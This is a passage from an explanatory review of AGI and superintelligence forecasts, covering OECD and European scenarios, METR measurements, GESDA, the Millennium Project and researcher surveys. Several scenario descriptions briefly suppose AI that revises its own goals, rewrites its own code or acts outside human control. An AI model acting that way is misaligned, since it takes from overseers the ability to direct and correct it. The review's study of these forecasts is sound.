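| Global AGI and ASI networks | AI matches and then far exceeds human intelligence, and makes some decisions itself | A user of services developed elsewhere |
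| Global AI winter | Developers never get false answers under control, and the investment bubble bursts | Starting research again, with less money |

Only the last two scenarios depend mainly on how capable AI becomes. The first requires a technical breakthrough, which the experts did not specify. In the second and third, Europe succeeds through its own choices, and technical progress plays a minor part. The set therefore covers AGI and collapse but includes little about the rates of progress in between.

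Cuhls says that in the AGI and ASI scenario, leadership in AI no longer matters because AI has become autonomous and its origin makes no difference. But in the same scenario large companies still own the systems and profit from them, so a government that depends on a foreign company's superintelligence would have good reason to care where it came from.

*The futures of artificial intelligence*, the final report by Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), presents three scenarios about "deep uncertainties" in how AI will develop. Its abstract doesn't mention AGI. The report sets out three strategic priorities: acting under uncertainty, strengthening competitiveness through adoption, and shaping a distinct European path.

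The second priority, adoption, is riskier than it looks. In the AI winter scenario, companies that had reorganised around unreliable systems would lose the most. In the AGI scenario, adoption would give Europeans useful services but no say over the systems behind them.

### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) directly vary the speed of technical progress across their scenarios. They reviewed research available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The working paper doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

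To describe what AI could do in each scenario, they used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. "Metacognition" here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. The scores for 2030 are the authors' illustrations:

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
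| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In a fourth scenario, Progress Stalls, every score stays where it was in late 2024. If progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but people still have to specify the work and review important decisions. If it continues, AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, within limits that people set. If it accelerates, AI matches or outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals.

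AGI and superintelligence are two variants of Progress Accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues' version of AGI scores 5 on all nine scales, so it must also match people at physical work. Superintelligence scores 5 on the two physical scales and above 5 on the other seven. Progress Accelerates would count as AGI under the British government's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, but it falls short of the OECD version because its robots aren't good enough.

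The case for a stall rests partly on disappointing results from larger models. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, yet GPT-4.5 did not rank above an updated GPT-4o in a public comparison based on users' preferences. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI to the one in passenger aircraft speeds, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off. But user preferences can fail to reflect progress on difficult tasks. GPT-5 also ranked poorly, although it scored 99.6% on a school mathematics competition on which GPT-4o had scored 42%. Five years without any useful new algorithm would also be unusual.

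Rising costs could slow progress, because each generation of GPT models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. AI could also follow the pattern of antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after researchers had found the easy ones. But better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters also expected the five American companies that invest most to spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, much of it on data centres.

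Progress at the recent pace would resemble Moore's law, the repeated doubling of chips' computing power over decades. Estimates suggest that developers can keep scaling up until 2030, when a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. Even with enough electricity, scaling may not fix some weaknesses, such as those in continual learning, the ability to keep building up skills after release.

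Acceleration depends partly on AI helping to develop better AI, and the evidence on that was mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI assistants helped programmers complete 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools, though they believed they were faster. These trials tested tools from early 2025 or before, so they provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

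Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any scenario or variant by 2030. The specialists they interviewed expected abilities in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues. Some also considered superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, so an outcome with a 2% chance and one with a 40% chance could both count as "plausible".

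The scenarios also fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI that Bengio chairs. According to a note on the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, they contributed "empirical foresight" to the review's safety assessment. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank the review's writing team for its input and interviewed Bengio, among others. Because each informed the other, agreement between the review and the scenarios supports the scenarios less than agreement between independent groups would.

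### Progress by late 2026

The OECD scenarios include numbers that allow an early check. Hobbs and colleagues took METR's estimate that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person 137 minutes, with a 50% success rate. They then projected that length to mid-2030 under four assumptions about its seven-month doubling time, and the same assumptions give approximate figures for November 2026:

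| Scenario | Assumption | November 2026 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 6–8 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 10 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | 11–14 hours | More than a month |

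The projection uses 24-hour days, so 24 days is 576 hours of work, or about three and a half months at a normal job. That is considerably longer than the "roughly a month" in the description of Progress Continues.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), leading models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of those tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, nearly three times what even Progress Accelerates implies for that month. If the pace holds, AI will reach the 576 hours given in Progress Continues in early 2028, more than two years ahead of that scenario.

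Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary", and the choice strongly affects the projected date. They calculate that Progress Accelerates would come about in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

The 2025 and 2026 measurements aren't strictly comparable. In the spring of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Even so, progress has outpaced the OECD's fastest path unless METR's figure is almost three times too high.

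Results were weaker on work that is harder to check than software. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

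None of the four main scenarios fits this pattern, because in all of them the different abilities keep improving at roughly their past relative rates. The closest in shape is a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but not at judging its own work. But Hobbs and colleagues made it a variant of Progress Stalls, and the coding abilities of late 2026 are far beyond what a stall would produce. A government that uses these scenarios should track software and judgement separately, because software can be ahead of Progress Accelerates while judgement is closer to Progress Slows.

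The Progress Stalls scenario is already wrong about software, since AI passed the scenario's four-hour ceiling by February 2026. Progress could still plateau later and at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a halt.

### What a European Delphi found about policy

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi survey method that aims to bring out disagreements about policy. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-nine people took part, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 the second and 12 both. Most worked in universities, think tanks or EU institutions. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

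About 81% of the panel thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The panel's hopes often differed widely from its expectations. For example, 86% wanted robust global treaties or governing bodies for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and found a similar gap for citizens' participation in AI policy.

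The respondents disagreed about whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, with 58% in favour and 21% against. They were also divided over whether other countries would copy European rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the dangers of the most advanced systems. The last dispute reflects a deeper one between respondents concerned about existential risks and those who prioritised nearer problems such as disinformation, discrimination and the power of large companies.

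The questionnaire did not ask when AGI would arrive. The closest question was about the next two decades. Over that period, 36% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be transformative, and 18% expected the risks to be extreme.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a Policy Delphi suits a fast-moving technology because it shows which policies experts want but consider unrealistic. They found the written comments especially useful for explaining disagreements that were not visible in the scores. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they did not compare the method with interviews or a workshop, which might have produced the same comments more quickly.

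Their version also left out part of what distinguishes a Delphi from two ordinary surveys. They gave the second-round panel only general findings from the first round, and seven of its 19 members were new. They therefore couldn't observe experts changing their minds after seeing the group's detailed answers. Their measure of consensus is also generous. They report high agreement (82%) that severe safety restrictions on larger models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of those people had chosen the neutral answer.

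The findings took from mid-2024 until December 2025 to appear. By then the Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, whose future the panel had discussed. Some answers remained relevant despite the delay. For example, respondents thought that enough money and staff for enforcement mattered most for keeping the law up to date, a view that doesn't depend on what the latest model can do.

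### A think tank starts from AI research

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also wrote scenarios for European policymakers, but it made the automation of AI research one of the main variables. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five storylines, each with two endings. CFG developed them between August 2024 and April 2025:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether developers can keep very capable systems to their goals, and whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest.
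2. It treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations.
3. It discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the others into about ten stories.
4. Twenty experts commented on the drafts. CFG left out people with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests away from the result.

The storylines are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits without becoming general, and Europe builds on freely available models while American investment stalls. In Takeoff, AI systems that improve themselves drive rapid progress. CFG decided against giving probabilities for the storylines.

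CFG's selection makes the set look more dangerous than the method alone would. CFG left out the scenario in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can automate AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. In November 2024, an American commission had already recommended a race to AGI, which makes this assumption look doubtful.

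These exercises also share some contributors. CFG's experts included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian scenarios, and CFG thanks Hobbs and Docherty of the OECD for individual contributions. The three sets of scenarios are useful for exploring what a very rapid advance might involve, but the fact that all three include one does not amount to three independent judgements that it could happen.

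### Why Europeans ask about adoption

The Commission asked its contractors to study European industry, research and innovation, so the emphasis on adoption and competitiveness was to be expected. The sprint's inclusion of AGI and ASI by 2040 shows that the participants did not dismiss them.

CEPS, another Brussels think tank, ran a similar study. For *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 21 experts how AI could reshape Europe's innovation systems and labour markets by 2045. The experts considered both an exponential path for AI's abilities and a logarithmic one, on which gains become steadily smaller, as Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) explain in *Through the silicon crystal ball*. They used these paths to examine work and innovation, and did not set out to date AGI.

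European researchers do give dates when they ask about AGI directly. RAND Europe's *The geopolitics of AGI*, a paper written with CFG and several universities, concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The difference between this paper and the Commission's study therefore doesn't show that Europeans expect AGI later than other people.

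The choice of question may still be evidence of when officials expect AGI. Officials who expected it within five years would probably ask about security and control first, as the Canadian workshop's hosts did. Several of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents said they were more concerned about near- and medium-term harms than about existential risk. They may expect AGI later, or doubt that it would be an existential threat. But only five policymakers answered each round, too few to tell what the Commission believes.

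The EU also has a practical reason to concentrate on adoption. Mehnert and colleagues list fragmented markets, limited access to data, skills shortages and investment gaps among Europe's problems, and the EU has some power over all of them. It has much less influence over how quickly American and Chinese companies improve their models. Adoption is therefore a sensible subject for the Commission whatever it thinks about AGI, but studying adoption is not a substitute for planning for AGI. RAND Europe's paper recommends that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the political weight of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Whoever wrote it would have to say how soon they expect AGI, which the Commission's 2040 study did not require anyone to do.

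## International panels of scientists: the GESDA radar and the Millennium Project

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that briefs diplomats on coming science, expects that in about 25 years AI will handle and explore the physical world much as people do. It gives no date for AGI. The Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, has consulted hundreds of people about how the world should govern AGI, and its main results are rules and scenarios rather than a date for AGI. Both rely on invited experts from many countries, so their results depend heavily on who is invited and who accepts.

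### How GESDA consults scientists

GESDA publishes the Science Breakthrough Radar, which covers expected advances in fields from AI to ecology. The first edition came out in October 2021, and GESDA (2025) released the fifth, called the 2026 Radar, on 15 October 2025.

The forecasts come from workshops. For each topic, an academic chair leads a group of prominent researchers in an online meeting of two to four hours, divided into four sub-fields. The participants receive three questions beforehand: what breakthroughs may lie ahead, what obstacles stand in the way, and when researchers might overcome those obstacles over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA's writers turn the discussion into a short brief, which the participants can edit and the chair approves. GESDA publishes the participants' names but doesn't attribute remarks to anyone, and it doesn't ask them to agree.

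GESDA uses a separate survey to score the topics. In 2022, it contacted 8,680 researchers, chosen for their publication and citation records, their expertise and, as far as possible, their location (GESDA, 2022). It received 743 replies, which is 8.6%, although GESDA gives the response rate as about 6.3%. The respondents judged how soon advances would mature and how much they would matter, but did not write the forecasts.

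Headline figures therefore exaggerate how many people contributed to any one forecast. GESDA's *A Letter from the Chairmen* credits the fifth edition to 2,500 scientists in 40 areas of research. For the first edition, 104 scientists took part in workshops on 18 topics, about six per topic.

Patrick Aebischer, GESDA's vice-chairman, explained the choice of horizons at the 2021 launch. He said scientists readily describe their plans for the next year or two but are much less used to saying where their field will be in 5, 10 or 25 years (GESDA, 2022). GESDA intends the longest horizon to give diplomats and the public time to debate a technology before it arrives. It also wants to counter the habit of focusing on today's trends and neglecting slower but more important ones.

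GESDA's format affects its dates. The first edition listed 216 breakthroughs, which is 18 topics times four sub-fields times three horizons. Each sub-field apparently had to supply one item for each horizon, even if its researchers didn't expect progress to be evenly spaced. A panel that expects something in 16 years has to list it under 10 or 25 years.

### What GESDA expects from AI

Counted from late 2025, the horizons in GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Radar's current entry on the subject, fall around 2030, 2035 and 2050:

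| Sub-field | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Current designs keep improving; new ones learn from less data | Models combine more kinds of information; ways of keeping them to ethical standards reach practical use | Models show "adaptive creativity" and help to make breakthroughs in science and the arts |
| World models and embodied AI | Basic world models, tested in simulated environments | Agents plan better in open-ended tasks; robots keep learning from experience | Human-like manipulation and exploration, with advanced self-awareness |
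| AI for science | Faster discovery in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics | AI routinely helps to generate hypotheses in some fields | AI generates and tests theories by itself and starts to contribute foundational principles |
| Foundations of AI | More robust systems that can reason about causes | New ways of representing knowledge replace models based on correlation | Models aligned with human values are standard |

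GESDA uses neither "AGI" nor "ASI" in this entry. A single system with every ability in the last column would meet most definitions of AGI. It would also come close to meeting the Chinese 2049 report's definition of ASI, which requires "paradigm-level" discoveries, and the two sources give almost the same date. But GESDA gives the four sub-fields separate timelines and doesn't claim that one system will combine all these abilities.

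Like the Chinese contributors, the scientists behind the entry believe that intelligence depends on a body. AI's progress in software and mathematics is evidence against this belief, and its progress in mathematics is also already ahead of GESDA's timetable for AI in science.

Unlike the Chinese report, GESDA gives dates for progress on safety. It expects early safety constraints in the design of AI systems around 2030, practical methods for keeping generative AI to ethical standards around 2035, and alignment with human values as standard only around 2050. Yet GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* already describes AI as outperforming people in a widening range of tasks. If both the forecast and this description are right, very capable systems will be in use for about 25 years before reliable alignment becomes standard.

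GESDA's survey scores are a poor guide to how close an advance is. Its "Anticipation Potential" score is meant to show where early action could matter most. In 2022 a breakthrough scored higher if researchers expected it sooner, because GESDA reasoned that a closer date made preparation more necessary. Under the current method a breakthrough scores higher if it is further away, because there is more time to influence it. Scores from before and after the change therefore can't be compared. Generative AI now scores relatively low partly because it has already arrived.

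### Which expectations moved closer

GESDA previewed its first map of AI in May 2021 at AMLD, a machine-learning conference at the Swiss university EPFL, while preparing the Radar. It expected deep learning to spread through more specialised applications over the next five years. It expected a "third wave" of systems with common sense and an understanding of context in 10 to 25 years. These systems would learn from much smaller datasets and perform "basic forms of reasoning". AGI would be a fourth wave, and researchers disagreed about whether it would come within 25 years.

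Reasoning has moved closest to the present. The 2021 preview placed its basic forms between 2031 and 2046. By about 2023, GESDA's *Deeper machine learning* already described the largest models as having "limited reasoning". The current entry places causal reasoning around 2030 and a deeper version around 2035. Learning from much less data, which was 10 to 25 years away in the 2021 preview, is now about five years away. The current AI entry does not repeat the preview's suggestion that quantum and biological computing might help machine learning in perhaps ten years.

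Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to compare. GESDA's *Co-Developing Accessible Advanced AI* (2022), a record of a session in October 2021, defines AGI as a machine's ability to perform tasks as well as people, with common sense and general reasoning, and places it "years away". The current entry puts human-like robots 25 years away but gives no date for this general ability. Counting the years from each new edition also hides delays. A development listed as 25 years away in both the 2021 and 2025 editions would have slipped from 2046 to 2050, but readers who looked only at the columns would think nothing had changed.

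Around 2023, GESDA reported that some researchers thought AI needed better methods, while many others thought that larger models could overcome the remaining problems well enough for many uses. Its 2025 summary described a "growing consensus" that new approaches are necessary. The evidence since 2023 gives both views some support. GESDA's earlier entry suggested that large models might mainly memorise, because they did much worse at mathematics and logic than at other tasks. Models have since become strong in both subjects, partly because they are larger and partly because of new training methods.

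### The Millennium Project's three studies

The Millennium Project first collected the views of 55 "AGI leaders" in the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions, according to its *Future AI* (2026). The questions covered how today's AI might develop into AGI, which initial conditions would keep an unwelcome superintelligence from emerging later, what values AGI should follow, and how countries could cooperate on rules while competing with one another.

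The project divides AI into three stages. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) serves limited purposes. AGI can learn, rewrite its own code and solve new problems about as well as people or better. ASI sets its own goals and acts outside human control and understanding. The project is mainly concerned with the step from ANI to AGI because it believes the rules in place when AGI appears will largely determine what kind of ASI follows.

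Both boundaries are debatable. The Millennium Project (2024) counts current and near-future generative AI as narrow, despite its wide range of uses. It also defines ASI as beyond human control, which rules out the Canadian scenarios in which a government controls a superintelligence. Whether people can control a system far more capable than themselves is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle.

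For the second phase, the project wanted politicians, diplomats, international lawyers, futurists and ethicists as well as AI experts, and recruited them mainly through its local groups around the world. 335 people from 65 countries took part in a Real-Time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. According to The Millennium Project's invitation, participants could return as often as they liked until 31 December 2023 to read what others had written and edit their own comments.

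Unlike Japan's large survey, a Real-Time Delphi lets participants see one another's reasons as well as the totals. But someone who answers in the first week and never returns sees few of the arguments, while someone who answers in the last week sees almost all of them. Researchers therefore can't easily tell how much the discussion changed people's minds.

The second phase examined how principles that many bodies had already published for AI could be applied to AGI. It produced 41 potential requirements for governing AGI and five models for governing it above the national level. The third phase produced five alternative scenarios, according to The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026). On 15 August 2026, The Millennium Project (2026) announced a book on all this work and promised in the headline to help "Prevent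 the Greatest Threat in Human History". It also lists a piece dated 2 September 2026 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

### The panel for the General Assembly's presidents

The work reached the United Nations through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the assembly's former presidents. Because of the study, the council asked Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, to form and chair a panel on AGI. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* names eight other members, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They served in a personal capacity.

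Their 2025 report called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI. It also proposed a global observatory to track progress, an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. These recommendations, made by nine individuals to a group of former officials, do not commit the UN or its member states to anything.

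The report is also not a second, independent opinion, because the Millennium Project's study led to the panel and the project's head chaired it. Bengio and Russell had also given interviews for the OECD scenarios, so the UN panel is another exercise that overlaps with those scenarios.

*Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (Glenn, January 2026) makes a case for acting now that doesn't require a precise date for AGI. International agreements often take many years, so governments might reasonably begin even if they expected AGI in 2045. But whether to accept a weaker agreement sooner depends on how soon they expect AGI, and the project's requirements and scenarios do not help with that.

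### Who accepts the invitation

Sceptics were probably under-represented in the Millennium Project's study of the transition to AGI. People who think AGI is impossible, or a century away, have little reason to comment on its global governance, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped to pay for the first phase. This does not discredit the answers. The second phase included more professions and countries, but not necessarily a wider range of beliefs, since a lawyer in Nairobi and a diplomat in Lima may both have joined because they were already worried about AGI.

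GESDA admits to a similar problem in its 2022 account of its methods. A small group of academics chose the topics, which are therefore biased towards those academics' research interests, worldviews and concerns. Most survey respondents were senior researchers based in Europe or North America. The workshop questions add another bias, because asking what breakthroughs lie ahead encourages people to describe some. A researcher who expects a sub-field to stall until 2050 has no obvious way to record that in the last column.

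Aebischer's defence is that leading scholars are probably best able to tell society where the trends are going, though he thinks they are the wrong people to decide what to do about them. That division of labour makes sense, since a random sample of scientists would know little about why robots struggle to learn from experience. But GESDA doesn't keep to it, because its survey also has researchers score how far advances in their field will change human identity and the organisation of society. They are not specialists in such questions, and they have an interest in their field appearing important.

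GESDA's first map suggests that the objection is only half right. The panel may well have overrated AI's importance, but it did not expect progress too soon. It placed basic reasoning at least ten years away, and GESDA was reporting a limited form of it about two years later. The panelists were mostly academics, and their doubts about simply making models larger may have led them to underestimate what companies could achieve by doing so. Aebischer had warned in 2021 that important AI work was moving into large private companies and that such exercises needed to include them. An invited panel shares the outlook of the group it comes from, which can make its dates too late as easily as too early.

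Specialists' knowledge is more useful for identifying obstacles than for predicting when they will be overcome. In 2021, GESDA's researchers described weaknesses that still matter, such as unreliable results and models that are hard to interpret, but the dates they expected became outdated much sooner.

The two organisations also handle disagreement differently. GESDA promises to retain "divergent viewpoints", and the text of its AI entry mentions disputes over whether language models can cope with the physical world. But its timeline gives one future per sub-field at each horizon and doesn't show how many researchers rejected it. The Millennium Project let participants read opposing comments directly. These were mostly about how to govern AGI, however, so participants could disagree with all 41 requirements without having to say whether they expected AGI.

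Surveys of broad samples of researchers reduce this problem, though people can decline those too. Organisers of invited panels could easily make it visible by asking everyone at the start when, if ever, they expect AGI. They could then check whether people who answered 2030 want different rules from people who answered 2100 or never. If both groups wanted an international observatory, a government could support one without first deciding which forecast to believe.

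## Academic surveys: what AI researchers and forecasters expect

In October 2023, AI researchers asked about tasks gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all of them by 2047, while those asked about jobs put the even chance at 2116. In spring 2026, a panel of experts and highly accurate forecasters estimated when AI would beat top professionals at non-physical work. Assuming this happens this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the forecasters' was 2047. Unlike most scenarios and invited workshops, these surveys attach probabilities to dates. Some of their forecasts can already be checked, and the dates for difficult mathematics were about twenty years too late.

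### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and its university collaborators. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, sent in May and June 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later rounds. The 2022 survey went to half of the authors at the same two conferences. The 2023 survey added four more conferences and journals, reached 18,459 working addresses and offered each participant $50.

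The surveys' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents receive a question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions include the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

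| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave machine intelligence a 50% chance barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Surveying more conferences doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the original two gave almost the same answers as those from the added conferences.

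Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought forward their expected date for the automation of everything by 13 years. Their dates for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, it is odd that researchers postponed a third of the tasks while expecting full automation sooner. The 13-year shift may partly reflect a change of mood about AI in general.

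Researchers with strong views about AGI don't seem to have dominated the sample. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI might arrive. But the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who didn't, which is a drawback because companies build the leading models.

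Where people studied also affected their answers. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined. A change in who replies could therefore move the overall forecast by several years even if no one changed their mind.

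The surveys give no date for superintelligence, but respondents estimated the chance that AI would be "vastly better" than people at all professions within a set time after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers in 2023 were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These suggest a typical gap of a decade or more, which is closer to the 19 years in the Chinese 2049 report than to the roughly two years that Metaculus users expect.

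AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published a later round, so its newest answers are three years old and predate the systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Why tasks and jobs gave dates 69 years apart

In all three surveys, respondents expected full automation of occupations more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence. Full automation should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the contradictory forecasts.

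The preceding questions may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The jobs group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. After considering specific jobs such as surgery, they may have found full automation harder to believe in than people who had only read the word "task". Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually adopting the machines.

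AI researchers' forecasts for their own profession are inconsistent with their forecasts for AI in general. In 2016, the typical respondent expected the full automation of AI research to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. But the forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task, including AI research, was 45 years.

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues offer the explanation that full automation requires deployment. The instruction to think about feasibility counts against this, though some respondents may have misread the question. Sarma and colleagues also attach an easier definition to the 2047 date, on which machines need only do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The researchers gave that date for machines that are better and cheaper at everything, so the error makes them look more cautious than they were. Language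 models drafted most of the review's text for Sarma and colleagues to check, and they missed this error.

A third question gives some reason to prefer the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what share of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at those rates, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042, which is much closer to 2047 than to 2116. This is weak evidence, because one area can reach human level long before AI as a whole does.

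### How thousands of answers become one year

Half of the respondents in each group received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the year in which they expected the chance to reach each one. The other half received fixed years and gave the probabilities. The two forms should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first produced a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second produced a 50% chance by 2057.

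This gap is wider than the well-known 13-year shift between the surveys. The shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used the same mix of question forms in both rounds, and even the form that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined figure for 2022. But nobody knows which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, which makes the published date of 2047 a compromise between two groups who answered differently.

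The calculation has four steps:

1. Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through the three points. It gives that person's probability for every year.
3. For each year, they average the probabilities from all the curves.
4. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

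When a survey publishes the year in which respondents' average probability of AGI reaches 50%, that year can differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose three of five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 60%, and the other two put it at 10%. The middle respondent's date would be 2050 or earlier, but the average chance is 40%, so the published date will be later than 2050.

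"Never" answers have a particularly strong effect on the combined forecast. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years. If a third of respondents thought full automation would never be feasible, the average probability among the others would have to reach 75% before the combined forecast reached 50%. This may help explain the very late dates for full automation, because a respondent has to think of only one occupation that will always be human to answer "never".

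### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different samples. Since June 2025, its panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists has answered a new set of questions roughly every month. Members of the public and "superforecasters" also answer the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first working paper, explains that most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site. The questions in the tournament and on the site were mainly about geopolitics.

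The experts' 2050 date comes from the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047, three years before the experts'.

The dates are close to the 2047 from AI Impacts, but they describe different things. The institute leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. Both conditions should make its AGI arrive earlier than the machines in the AI Impacts question, which are better and cheaper than people at everything. Yet its panel gave dates at least as late, even though it answered two and a half years further into the AI boom. Part of the reason could be that the institute requires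 a commercial product that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel may also be more cautious than the researchers who answered in 2023.

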